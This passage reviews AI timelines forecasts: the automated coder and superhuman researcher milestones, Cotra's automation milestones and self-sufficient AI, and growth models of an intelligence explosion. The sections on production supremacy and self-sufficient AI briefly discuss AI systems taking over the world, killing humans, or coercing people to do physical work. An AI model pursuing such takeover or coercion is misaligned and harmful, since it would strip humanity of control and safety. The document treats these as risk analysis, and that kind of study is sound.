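The December model kept the superexponential curve, though users can turn it off. With a constant doubling time and his other inputs unchanged, Kokotajlo's date for automated coding moved five years later, to 2034. The disputed curve therefore shifted the date as much as all the corrections together.

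The automated coder (AC) replaced the SC as the main coding milestone. In the model, an AC is an AI that, with 5% of a company's compute, could get as much coding done by itself as the company's programmers would without AI. A SAR now only has to match a team in which everyone is as good as the company's best researcher. Previously, it had to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous than human researchers.

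The group also added top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, an AI meets this standard if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources. ASI is defined using the same set of jobs, but the AI must exceed the best human by twice the margin between the best human and the median professional. The SIAR is still in the model, between SAR and ASI, but the group now leaves it out of its main forecasts.

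The group gives little explanation for replacing the SC. In a comment under AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo describes the AC as a somewhat weaker milestone that seems more appropriate. The AC has the clear advantage of depending less on cost. Under the 2025 definition, AI that replaced every programmer and worked ten times faster would not have been an SC, even though the company would have changed completely. Lifland and Jurkovic added about four months to their forecast for capable AI to become fast and cheap enough to qualify, with a range of two weeks to two and a half years.

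TED-AI fills a different gap. The 2025 series had no milestone between AI that is superhuman at AI research and AI that is superhuman at everything, but an AI that had mastered AI research might still be mediocre at other work, such as law.

### Research taste

A company with an AC can have the code for almost any experiment as soon as someone thinks of it. But it still has a limited number of chips, so progress comes to depend on which experiments it runs. Research taste is the ability to choose good research directions and experiments, and to learn from the results. In the December model, an AC becomes a SAR when its research taste matches that of the best human researcher.

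Better research taste could speed up AI progress considerably. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 survey suggested that a company full of researchers as good as its best would make progress about six times as fast as one full of median researchers. Better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25. If that is right, an AI whose taste improved from median to top would make as much progress with 100 experiments as it previously made with 325. The estimate comes from eight people, but it explains why, after AC, more coding ability would matter less and less while better taste would keep helping.

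In the model, the time from AC to SAR depends on three things. The first is how much automated coding speeds up research, given that experiments still need compute. The second is how good AI's research taste is when the AC arrives, because coding and taste don't necessarily improve together. The third is how quickly taste improves as AI progresses. The group had no direct measurements of this rate in 2025, so it looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other abilities.

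Once AI does all the research, better research taste can speed up the work that produces still better taste. The group calls it a "taste-only singularity" if this alone makes each doubling of the research speedup come faster than the last. With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the last. A taste-only singularity does occur in 38% of the simulations, which sample many combinations of inputs. In the 2025 takeoff model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. Whether automated research would actually speed itself up depends on the returns to research.

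A fast takeoff is still possible without this feedback, because the company keeps getting more chips. The December model gave a 43% chance that ASI would follow AC within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will help design and make chips and speed up the wider economy.

### Three ways to date the automated coder

The model estimates how much effective compute it would take to build an automated coder, then when a leading company will have that much. The group infers the amount from a trend, which until August 2026 was METR's time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two others, coding uplift and revenue.

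The time horizon is the easiest of the three to measure, but it isn't clear what horizon an AC would have. METR's tasks are much tidier than the work of a company's programmers, who deal with unclear requests and old code that nobody fully understands. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That may have been sensible, but no measurement established one year as the right threshold. The old disagreement about superexponential growth also remains.

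Revenue measures whether customers find AI useful enough to pay for. The method fits a curve to how a leading company's revenue has risen with the ability of its models, then extends the curve to the revenue a company with an AC might have. But there's no particular revenue at which programmers become unnecessary. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and how much of its compute the company sells to customers instead of using for research.

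Lifland and colleagues prefer coding uplift, the uplift in programmers' work alone. It has a more natural end point, since AI that can replace programmers must give a very large uplift. They extend the trend in uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which puts the AC in May 2028.

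The waiting time is proportional to the doubling time. The AC arrives in November 2027 if uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months, and in June 2029 if it doubles every 8 months. The end point matters much less. Raising the uplift at AC to 32, the full model's median, lengthens the wait by less than four months.

The doubling time is hard to estimate. Anthropic's staff surveys showed coding uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues thought part of the rise came from one unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, and corrected the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had the impression that progress was slower.

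The present uplift is uncertain too. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true uplift in August was 1.2, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 0.2 to 19, and the automated coder arrives in May 2029, a year later than on Kokotajlo's numbers. If the uplift was 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, the automated coder arrives in autumn 2027.

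Lifland and colleagues were surprised that the three trends gave similar dates for the automated coder, and found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the inputs were independent, but the same forecasters chose them all. Each trend also depends on at least one number that nobody has measured.

The simple uplift calculation also leaves out any further speedup from AI doing research. The full model includes it and lets the doubling time shrink as AI automates more coding. Kokotajlo's overall median for the automated coder in August was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple calculation gives.

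### Later, then earlier

The table gives the median dates from each round of forecasts, after the forecasters had adjusted the models' results using their own judgment.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
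| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Several newspapers reported around the start of 2026 that the group had postponed its prediction from 2027 to the 2030s. The two dates were not comparable, because 2027 was the single year the forecasters had thought most likely in April 2025. Their medians were already later then, since they also gave some weight to a long stretch of years after 2027. Kokotajlo's median for the SC moved by less than two years between April and December. Lifland's moved by about two years, while the model's dates moved by as much as five, because he had never fully believed the model's earlier dates.

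In April 2026 the dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives faster progress in coding as the main reason. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. Coding agents had also quickly become commercially important, with Anthropic's Claude Code reaching annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

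The August update changed the dates less, but the uncertainty was still large. Lifland's 80% interval for the AC ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030. Their upper bounds were about 40 years apart, even though they had built the model together and seen nearly all the same evidence.

### The November 2026 update

By November the forecasters nearly agreed on the main date. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a SAR in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

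Their main reason was a study in which METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, Kokotajlo had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. That acceleration would also put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found measurable progress running at only about 65% of the scenario's pace.

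The update estimates the date of the SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can automate | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
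| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson of AI improving its own software | During 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match the 1.7 acceleration | February 2027 |

The straight-line method gives a date in 2027 even though it assumes no further acceleration from automation. If progress has recently sped up and stays at its new pace, a SAR could arrive soon without an intelligence explosion first. Davidson's model depends on much stronger assumptions. It gives superintelligence in about a year only if AI can keep speeding up its own progress through software alone.

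To get the earliest date, February 2027, the group ran its model many times with different inputs and kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 by November 2026. Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but the runs that passed are unusual. In the median one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If AI hasn't reached that level, the acceleration must have come from something else, and February is probably too early. The date also moves later if the filter requires an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, because AI's contribution was growing more slowly at that point than in most of the runs that passed.

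Six methods give more support to a 2027 date than one would, but they aren't independent, because several rely on METR's estimate or on information from Anthropic's staff. If METR's guess about AI's share is too high, or if Anthropic is unlike its competitors, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted part of METR's report, so outsiders can't check all the reasoning. Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

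The condition about deliberate slowdown also matters, because the forecasters are trying to bring one about. They argue that companies don't know how to make a SAR safe and should pause, or at least slow down, until there is an international agreement. A pause would make a SAR in 2027 less likely without showing that the forecast was wrong. A shortage of chips or an unexpected technical obstacle would count against the forecast, since neither is deliberate. If companies slow down for several reasons at once, it may be impossible to tell whether the SAR would have arrived on time without the deliberate slowdown.

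## Milestones that ask what happens if humans are removed

The definitions of the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher both involve a hypothetical company that gives up its human staff and carries on with AI. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, applies a similar test to whole sectors of the economy. Cotra wanted precise definitions because changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

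### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Farms have far more machinery than they had in 1000 AD, but if nobody could do any farm work, the tractors would stand idle and the harvest would be zero. Cotra points out that removing humans has always cost every major sector 100% of its output. Three milestones mark how far AI has changed that:

- Adequacy is the first time a sector could produce anything at all without humans, however slowly.
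- Parity is the first time that losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the humans.
- Supremacy is the first time that removing the humans would raise output.

Chess has already passed the supremacy milestone. A person can draw against a chess program by playing every move another program suggests, but the person contributes nothing and costs money, so anyone trying to win the most games per dollar would leave the person out.

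The losses from removing humans and from removing machines can add up to more or less than 100%. Without machines, farmers would be back to medieval methods, and Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90%. Without farmers, yields would fall by 100%. These losses total more than 190% because most of the harvest depends on both people and machines, so it is counted twice. The total is less than 100% if, for example, a guard and a camera system watch the same warehouse and either would be enough, since removing just one of them would make no difference.

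If the sector produces H with humans alone, A with AI alone and T with both, then removing the AIs reduces output by T − H and removing the humans reduces it by T − A. The first loss is larger exactly when A is larger than H, so parity means that AI alone would produce more than humans alone, however well or badly the two work together.

| Milestone | Condition | Loss from removing humans |
|---|---|---|
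| Adequacy | A > 0 | Less than 100% |
| Parity | A > H | Less than the loss from removing AI |
| Cotra's earlier "full automation" | A > 0.75T | Less than 25% |
| Supremacy | A > T | Negative (output rises) |

The third row comes from Cotra's January predictions for 2026, published in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. AI research would count as fully or nearly fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading company would slow its progress on benchmarks by less than 25%. Cotra called the figure arbitrary and gave the milestone a 10% chance of being reached by the end of the year.

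This definition is stricter than parity if AI speeds up the company's progress by more than a third, because 0.75T is then larger than H. In her November calculation, Cotra assumes that AI has roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic. If so, T is about 2H, and AI alone would have to work about 1.5 times as fast as the staff alone to meet the January definition, but only as fast as the staff alone to reach parity.

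### A company with three tasks

A company can pass parity while it still depends heavily on people. Suppose every research project consists of three tasks, one after another, which take the following numbers of days:

| Task | Humans alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Running and analysing experiments | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Choosing experiments | 10 | 45 | 10 |
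| Whole project | 100 | 50 | 15 |

A project that takes 15 days with both humans and AIs would take 50 days without the humans, a 70% drop in pace, and 100 days without the AIs, an 85% drop. The company has passed parity, but it would still lose most of its speed without its people because AI takes four and a half times as long to find a good experiment.

To meet the January definition, the AI would have to choose experiments in less than 15 days, which would bring the whole project below 20 days. For supremacy, it would have to choose them about as fast as the humans do, or faster, depending on what the humans cost. If the AI could never find a useful experiment, it wouldn't even be adequate, although it would do the other two tasks 18 times as fast as people. AI may therefore reach parity despite doing a task badly, but it can't be adequate if there is a task it can't do at all.

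### Research and production

Cotra applies the three thresholds to both AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. She expects these two sectors to set the pace for every other sector. AI production includes chips, chip factories, the companies that equip them, power plants, and everything else needed to make and run AI.

In April 2026, Cotra thought AI research was very close to adequacy and would get there within a couple of years. In her full post on Planned Obsolescence, she estimates another couple of years to reach parity and up to one more to reach supremacy. The last step is short because a company at parity would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. This assumes those researchers have enough chips to test their ideas, which parity doesn't guarantee. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026) gives Cotra's date for research parity as early 2030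 and Ryan Greenblatt's as early 2031.

Those dates now look late, because Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027. A SAR must outdo a team of the world's best researchers, which is harder than outdoing a company's actual staff, so research should reach parity by the time a SAR arrives.

Cotra expects the three production milestones to follow because the AIs this process produces could learn new skills, such as operating robots, mining ore and making semiconductors, from far less data. Reaching the milestones would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. By production supremacy, human involvement would hinder any physical goal whose success an outsider could check, such as generating energy or sending something into space. Every country would rely on an automated military, and Cotra thinks AI systems could trivially take over the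 world if they wanted to.

### Whether anyone could tell

Nobody would notice when AI reached research adequacy, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it. Cotra's best guess in April was that AI agents working without humans would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she couldn't rule out that tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code for years would advance the field a little.

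They might manage it by dividing up the work. In a March post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that most very long software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, AIs that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any size, with some of them planning and the rest carrying out the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since splitting a six-month project that cleanly might take two months. Recent models can't consistently do tasks that long, so the idea remains largely untested.

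Parity is hard to check too. A company can measure how much faster it works with a better model, but it won't fire all its researchers as a test. Judges have to imagine the result, and they may disagree about details such as whether the AIs get a month to prepare. Epoch AI's more practical approach is a list of over sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. But averaging such ratings would hide the tasks that still need people, which matter most for adequacy. If AI scored 5 on two of the three tasks above and 0 on the other, the average would be 3.3, but the company would finish nothing without people.

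The result also depends on what the sector includes. If "AI research" means only the work of a company's technical staff, AI could be adequate while outside experts still wrote its training problems and electricians still maintained its data centres. The same AI might fail if the sector included those people. The boundary is harder to draw for production, because chip factories need chemicals, chemical plants need mines, and mines need trucks and spare parts.

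### AI that could survive without people

Imagining that all humans are gone is one way to avoid arguing about the boundary. In another Planned Obsolescence post, from January 2026, Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, along with the physical infrastructure it runs on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

This is close to adequacy in AI production but stricter, because the population has to grow. Suppose an AI population runs on a million chips, a fifth of them fail each year, and its robots can make 100,000 new ones a year. Production is adequate because output is above zero, but the population is shrinking.

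The AIs would need robots to repair power plants and buildings just to stay switched on. They could make more copies of themselves for a while by improving their software's efficiency, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power sources. Over longer periods they would have to replace scarce materials and perhaps protect themselves against geomagnetic storms.

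AI could have the necessary abilities and still not meet the milestone. If people were still maintaining the power grid by hand when they were removed, AIs capable of running it might lose power before they had built the robots to take over. Cotra likes that the milestone depends on deployment, because she expects companies in the AI supply chain to automate their work within a couple of years of being able to. People who doubt this disagree with her about the future, not just about a definition.

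The milestone also matters to the risk of human extinction, because AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. They could still take control earlier and rely on people for physical work, so Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions. She thinks AIs might become self-sufficient within five years and are more likely than not to do so within ten.

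### Robots, know-how and the mine in Chile

Cotra and Lee debate this forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra thinks humanoid robots aren't very useful yet mainly because they have bad brains, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands, which can't match human touch or control of force. He also worries about durability. When he wrote about Starship's sidewalk delivery robots six years earlier, they worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough.

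The number of robots available to work depends heavily on how long each one lasts. Suppose factories make 10,000 useful humanoids this year, about Cotra's estimate of current output, and double production every year. After ten years they will have made about 10 million, which might be enough if an AI civilisation needs millions of bodies, as Cotra supposes. Reaching 100 million, the low end of what Lee has in mind, would take just over 13 years. But if each robot broke down permanently after a week, the roughly 5 million made in the tenth year would keep only about 100,000 working at a time.

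Lee also doubts that the AIs would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know exists only in their heads. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on much of that knowledge, because demand for AI chips makes it profitable to build more factories and automate the work in them. Cotra adds that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable but isn't sure that automation is what would make them possible. He says most routine work in a chip factory is probably automated already, and the people are there to step in when something goes wrong.

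Supply chains make this problem worse. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of many jobs with specialised machines and hire people for the rest, which is usually cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Cotra expects general-purpose robotics to solve this problem. She thinks AI will learn many kinds of physical work at around the same time from very broad training, as it did with writing, coding and conversation.

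Lee's examples of slow progress come from a world in which people did nearly all the engineering, while Cotra is forecasting a world with much more capable AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she guessed that AI might control enough machinery to make more of itself within a year or two of surpassing the best experts at all remote work. Starship's experience isn't strong evidence against that. Still, even a brilliant designer may have to wait some time to find out whether a new elbow joint lasts ten years. AI might also avoid conventional robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines based on biology, though Lee thinks that could take decades.

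Both would watch the number, cost and quality of humanoid robots. Cotra would also like someone to map the whole AI supply chain and track how many people it needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today. This number may be a better milestone than self-sufficiency because it would show progress long before it reached zero. It also matters because an AI that needed only a thousand people might be able to recruit or coerce them, which would be much harder with ten million. Lee thinks AI could direct a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but that it would need tens of millions of people.

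### Three feedback loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) also expect research to come before production, but for somewhat different reasons. They describe three loops in which AI helps to make better or more plentiful AI. The last column gives their odds that each loop, once fully automated, would accelerate by itself, with each advance coming sooner than the last. The odds exclude human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

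| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways to make them | Many months to update factories and make enough chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

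Software comes first because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record how their own staff do it. Chip technology comes next. It is also mental work, but it is more varied, its experiments are physical, and experts at other companies pass much of their knowledge directly to apprentices. Chip production comes last because it also needs advanced robots.

Cotra's scheme puts chip design in the production sector, along with mines and power plants. AI could therefore reach supremacy in chip design, without any robots, before reaching adequacy in production as a whole. Splitting the sector, as Davidson and colleagues do, makes this progress easier to see.

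The slowest loop is also the one most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots in the same time, and if they also improve the design, the next doubling comes sooner. Doubling software research may achieve less, because the easy improvements run out. If the software loop is too weak, Davidson and colleagues think better chips or more factories could still bring about an intelligence explosion. It would probably be less sudden, and much of it might consist of visible construction projects.

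## When automated research would speed itself up

Automating AI research would almost certainly speed up progress at first, but progress would keep accelerating only if AI's ability to find improvements grew faster than the difficulty of finding them. Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion use some version of the same equation from economics to compare these two effects.

### The growth equation

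The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how forecasters apply it to AI software:

rate of improvement = constant × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI. L is the amount of research labour. The two Greek letters describe two kinds of diminishing returns:

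- λ (lambda) reflects duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of improvement. If λ is 0.6, it raises the rate by only about half, because some of the researchers spend their time on the same ideas.
- β (beta) reflects ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's yearly percentage improvement halves each time A quadruples.

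While humans do all the research, better software doesn't create more researchers, so a team of fixed size makes slower and slower progress in percentage terms. If AI supplies all the labour, L equals the compute for running AI researchers (C) times A. The equation becomes:

rate of improvement = constant × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Better software now provides more researchers, which adds λ to the exponent, but it also leaves fewer easy ideas, which subtracts β. With fixed compute, growth is exponential if the exponent is 1 and faster than exponential if it is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β, that is, when r = λ/β is greater than 1.

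Forecasters use r for the returns to research, but Ord uses it for the exponent itself. The two are easy to confuse because the threshold for acceleration is 1 for both. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the returns to research are 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.1.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month. Doubling efficiency takes two papers, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because the number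 of AIs writing them doubles each time.

### Two cases that start almost the same

Each doubling of software efficiency, A, multiplies its percentage growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last when λ is 0.6, and 1.07 times as long when λ is 0.4.

| Improvement in software | Time if λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | Time if λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
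|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (1 doubling) | 4 months | 4 months |
| 8-fold (3 doublings) | 11 months | 13 months |
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 17.5 months | 23 months |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 30 months | 56 months |
| About a million-fold (20 doublings) | 45 months | 14 years |
| Infinite | 60 months | Never |

These two cases are very different in the long run, but after the first year they are less than two months apart, and estimates of software efficiency aren't nearly precise enough to detect that gap. There might be no proof that research was speeding itself up until software was dozens of times more efficient.

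The infinite value in the last row comes from the equation and is not a prediction. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, derive the same threshold for a general measure of ability and show how limits on power, cooling and memory can rule out runaway growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that r must eventually fall below 1 in this model, because software can't improve forever on the same chips. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

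Progress can also be very fast with r below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times more efficient in under a year.

### Estimating r from human research

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the research. If software efficiency and the research workforce have both grown at steady rates, the extra researchers must have exactly made up for ideas getting harder to find. In the equation, λ times the growth rate of labour then equals β times the growth rate of software. So r, which is λ/β, is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of labour. Equivalently, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

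Eth and Davidson mostly use estimates by Epoch AI, which counted researchers to measure the effort going into each field:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

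They give the most weight to computer vision, where the range was 0.8 to 2.4, because it is the closest of these fields to today's AI. The last figure is much weaker evidence. It comes from dividing a typical 28% yearly improvement in algorithms by the roughly 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, but most programmers don't invent algorithms.

Even the computer vision estimate fits the equation imperfectly, because it measures how much less compute it takes to train a system, whereas A measures how many copies can run on the same chips. It also leaves out techniques that improve a model after its main training and improvements that let AI do new things. Eth and Davidson think accounting for each of these two omissions might double r, so they raise their best guess to between 1 and 4.

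They then halve it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more compute for experiments every year, whereas an explosion driven by software alone would happen without that growth. How much this matters depends largely on how easily labour can replace compute, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the same estimate for computer vision and make their adjustments one at a time:

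| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| None (computer vision) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training help too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Bigger computers no longer open up new easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up more of the easy improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the first only because large guesses in opposite directions nearly cancel out. The upward adjustments almost triple r, and the downward ones divide it by more than three. If more efficient training didn't make AI more capable, and the other adjustments stayed in proportion, r would be about 0.6 and progress would slow down.

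Davidson and Houlden check their answer by counting only improvements in how efficiently AI runs, which gives an r between 1 and 2. But the check leaves out the table's two reductions for fixed hardware, which would bring the whole range below 1.

### How large and fast the explosion would be

Davidson and Houlden also simulate what would happen after a company automated all of its AI research. They assume the company's AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Compute stays fixed. Each simulation draws four numbers at random:

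- The immediate speedup in software progress is between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.
- The initial value of r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The limit on how good software can get is between 6 and 16 years away at the recent pace of AI progress, with a median of 11.
- Doubling the labour doubles the pace of software progress between 0.15 and 0.6 times, with a median of 0.3. This is λ, reduced to allow for the experiments that labour can't replace.

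As software approaches its limit, r falls steadily to zero. The table gives the chance that the company would make a given amount of progress in a short time.

| AI progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

These years count progress from both software and compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that each has recently contributed half, so matching three years of AI progress with fixed compute takes six years' worth of software progress. They roughly estimate that the median forecast in *AI 2027* is more extreme than about 80% of their simulations.

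The 60% in the first row covers both a self-sustaining explosion and a large initial speedup that could produce the same result. If software progress becomes eight times as fast and stays there, the company gets six years' worth of progress in nine months.

The feedback loop adds little speed when all four inputs are at their medians. Software has recently doubled every three months on Davidson and Houlden's measure, so after an eightfold speedup the first doubling takes about 11 days. Under their formula, the doubling time then falls only to about 10 days before it starts to rise again. The company still gets three years of AI progress in about ten months, but nearly all of the speed comes from the initial eightfold speedup. The acceleration ends early because r starts only slightly above 1 and falls below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit on a logarithmic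 scale.

The more extreme results need a higher r and a distant limit, and the limit is probably the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training the first fully automated researchers will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning. They then estimate how much a learning system could improve on the brain, for example through better teaching material or faster communication between copies. Together, these estimates imply that software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient. The largest gain they cite from Epoch's data is a hundredfold over three years. The comparison with the brain suggests that a lot of improvement is possible, but it doesn't show whether AI could find that improvement without more hardware.

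In one variant of the simulation, AI speeds up research gradually before it can automate everything. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%, probably because this variant starts earlier, with a higher r and more room for improvement.

### More copies or better ones

The growth equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks this is implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

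Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the company gets more and more AI researchers, but they end up waiting for humans to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers has to cover more tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own returns to research, and progress speeds itself up only if both are above 1.

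Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) for capability, using the growth of METR's time horizon, and 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. It occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

The 49% estimate is close to the odds that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill gave for the software loop, but the agreement isn't very reassuring. If the central estimate of r is near 1 and the uncertainty is large in both directions, the odds will be close to even whatever the truth is. Tadepalli's most useful result is probably that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve more of the uncertainty than learning everything else in the model. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments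 and training, so 49% is not the overall probability of an explosion.

Ord points out that the standard equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence, because A measures efficiency. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter whenever that helped more. But a company with unlimited copies of an AI might still be unable to train it well for work whose quality is hard to check.

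The choice of measure can also make growth look more dramatic than it is. An AI's time horizon would become infinite if it never failed at the kinds of tasks in METR's tests, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity. The infinite time horizon in the 2025 model behind *AI 2027* therefore didn't have to mean unlimited intelligence.

### Putting a million researchers to work

Automation could increase research labour far more than any company has increased its staff, and λ might change with an increase that large. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for its value even now. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only a limited number of researchers can work usefully in parallel at any given time. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity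 in ten minutes, because they have to build and test one set of changes before they can design the next.

Better tools can raise this limit. AI researchers can share code and experimental results immediately, and a good system for coordinating them would allow more of them to work on the same project. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the amount of research labour, the standard equation still works.
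- If the limit rises more slowly than labour but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer.
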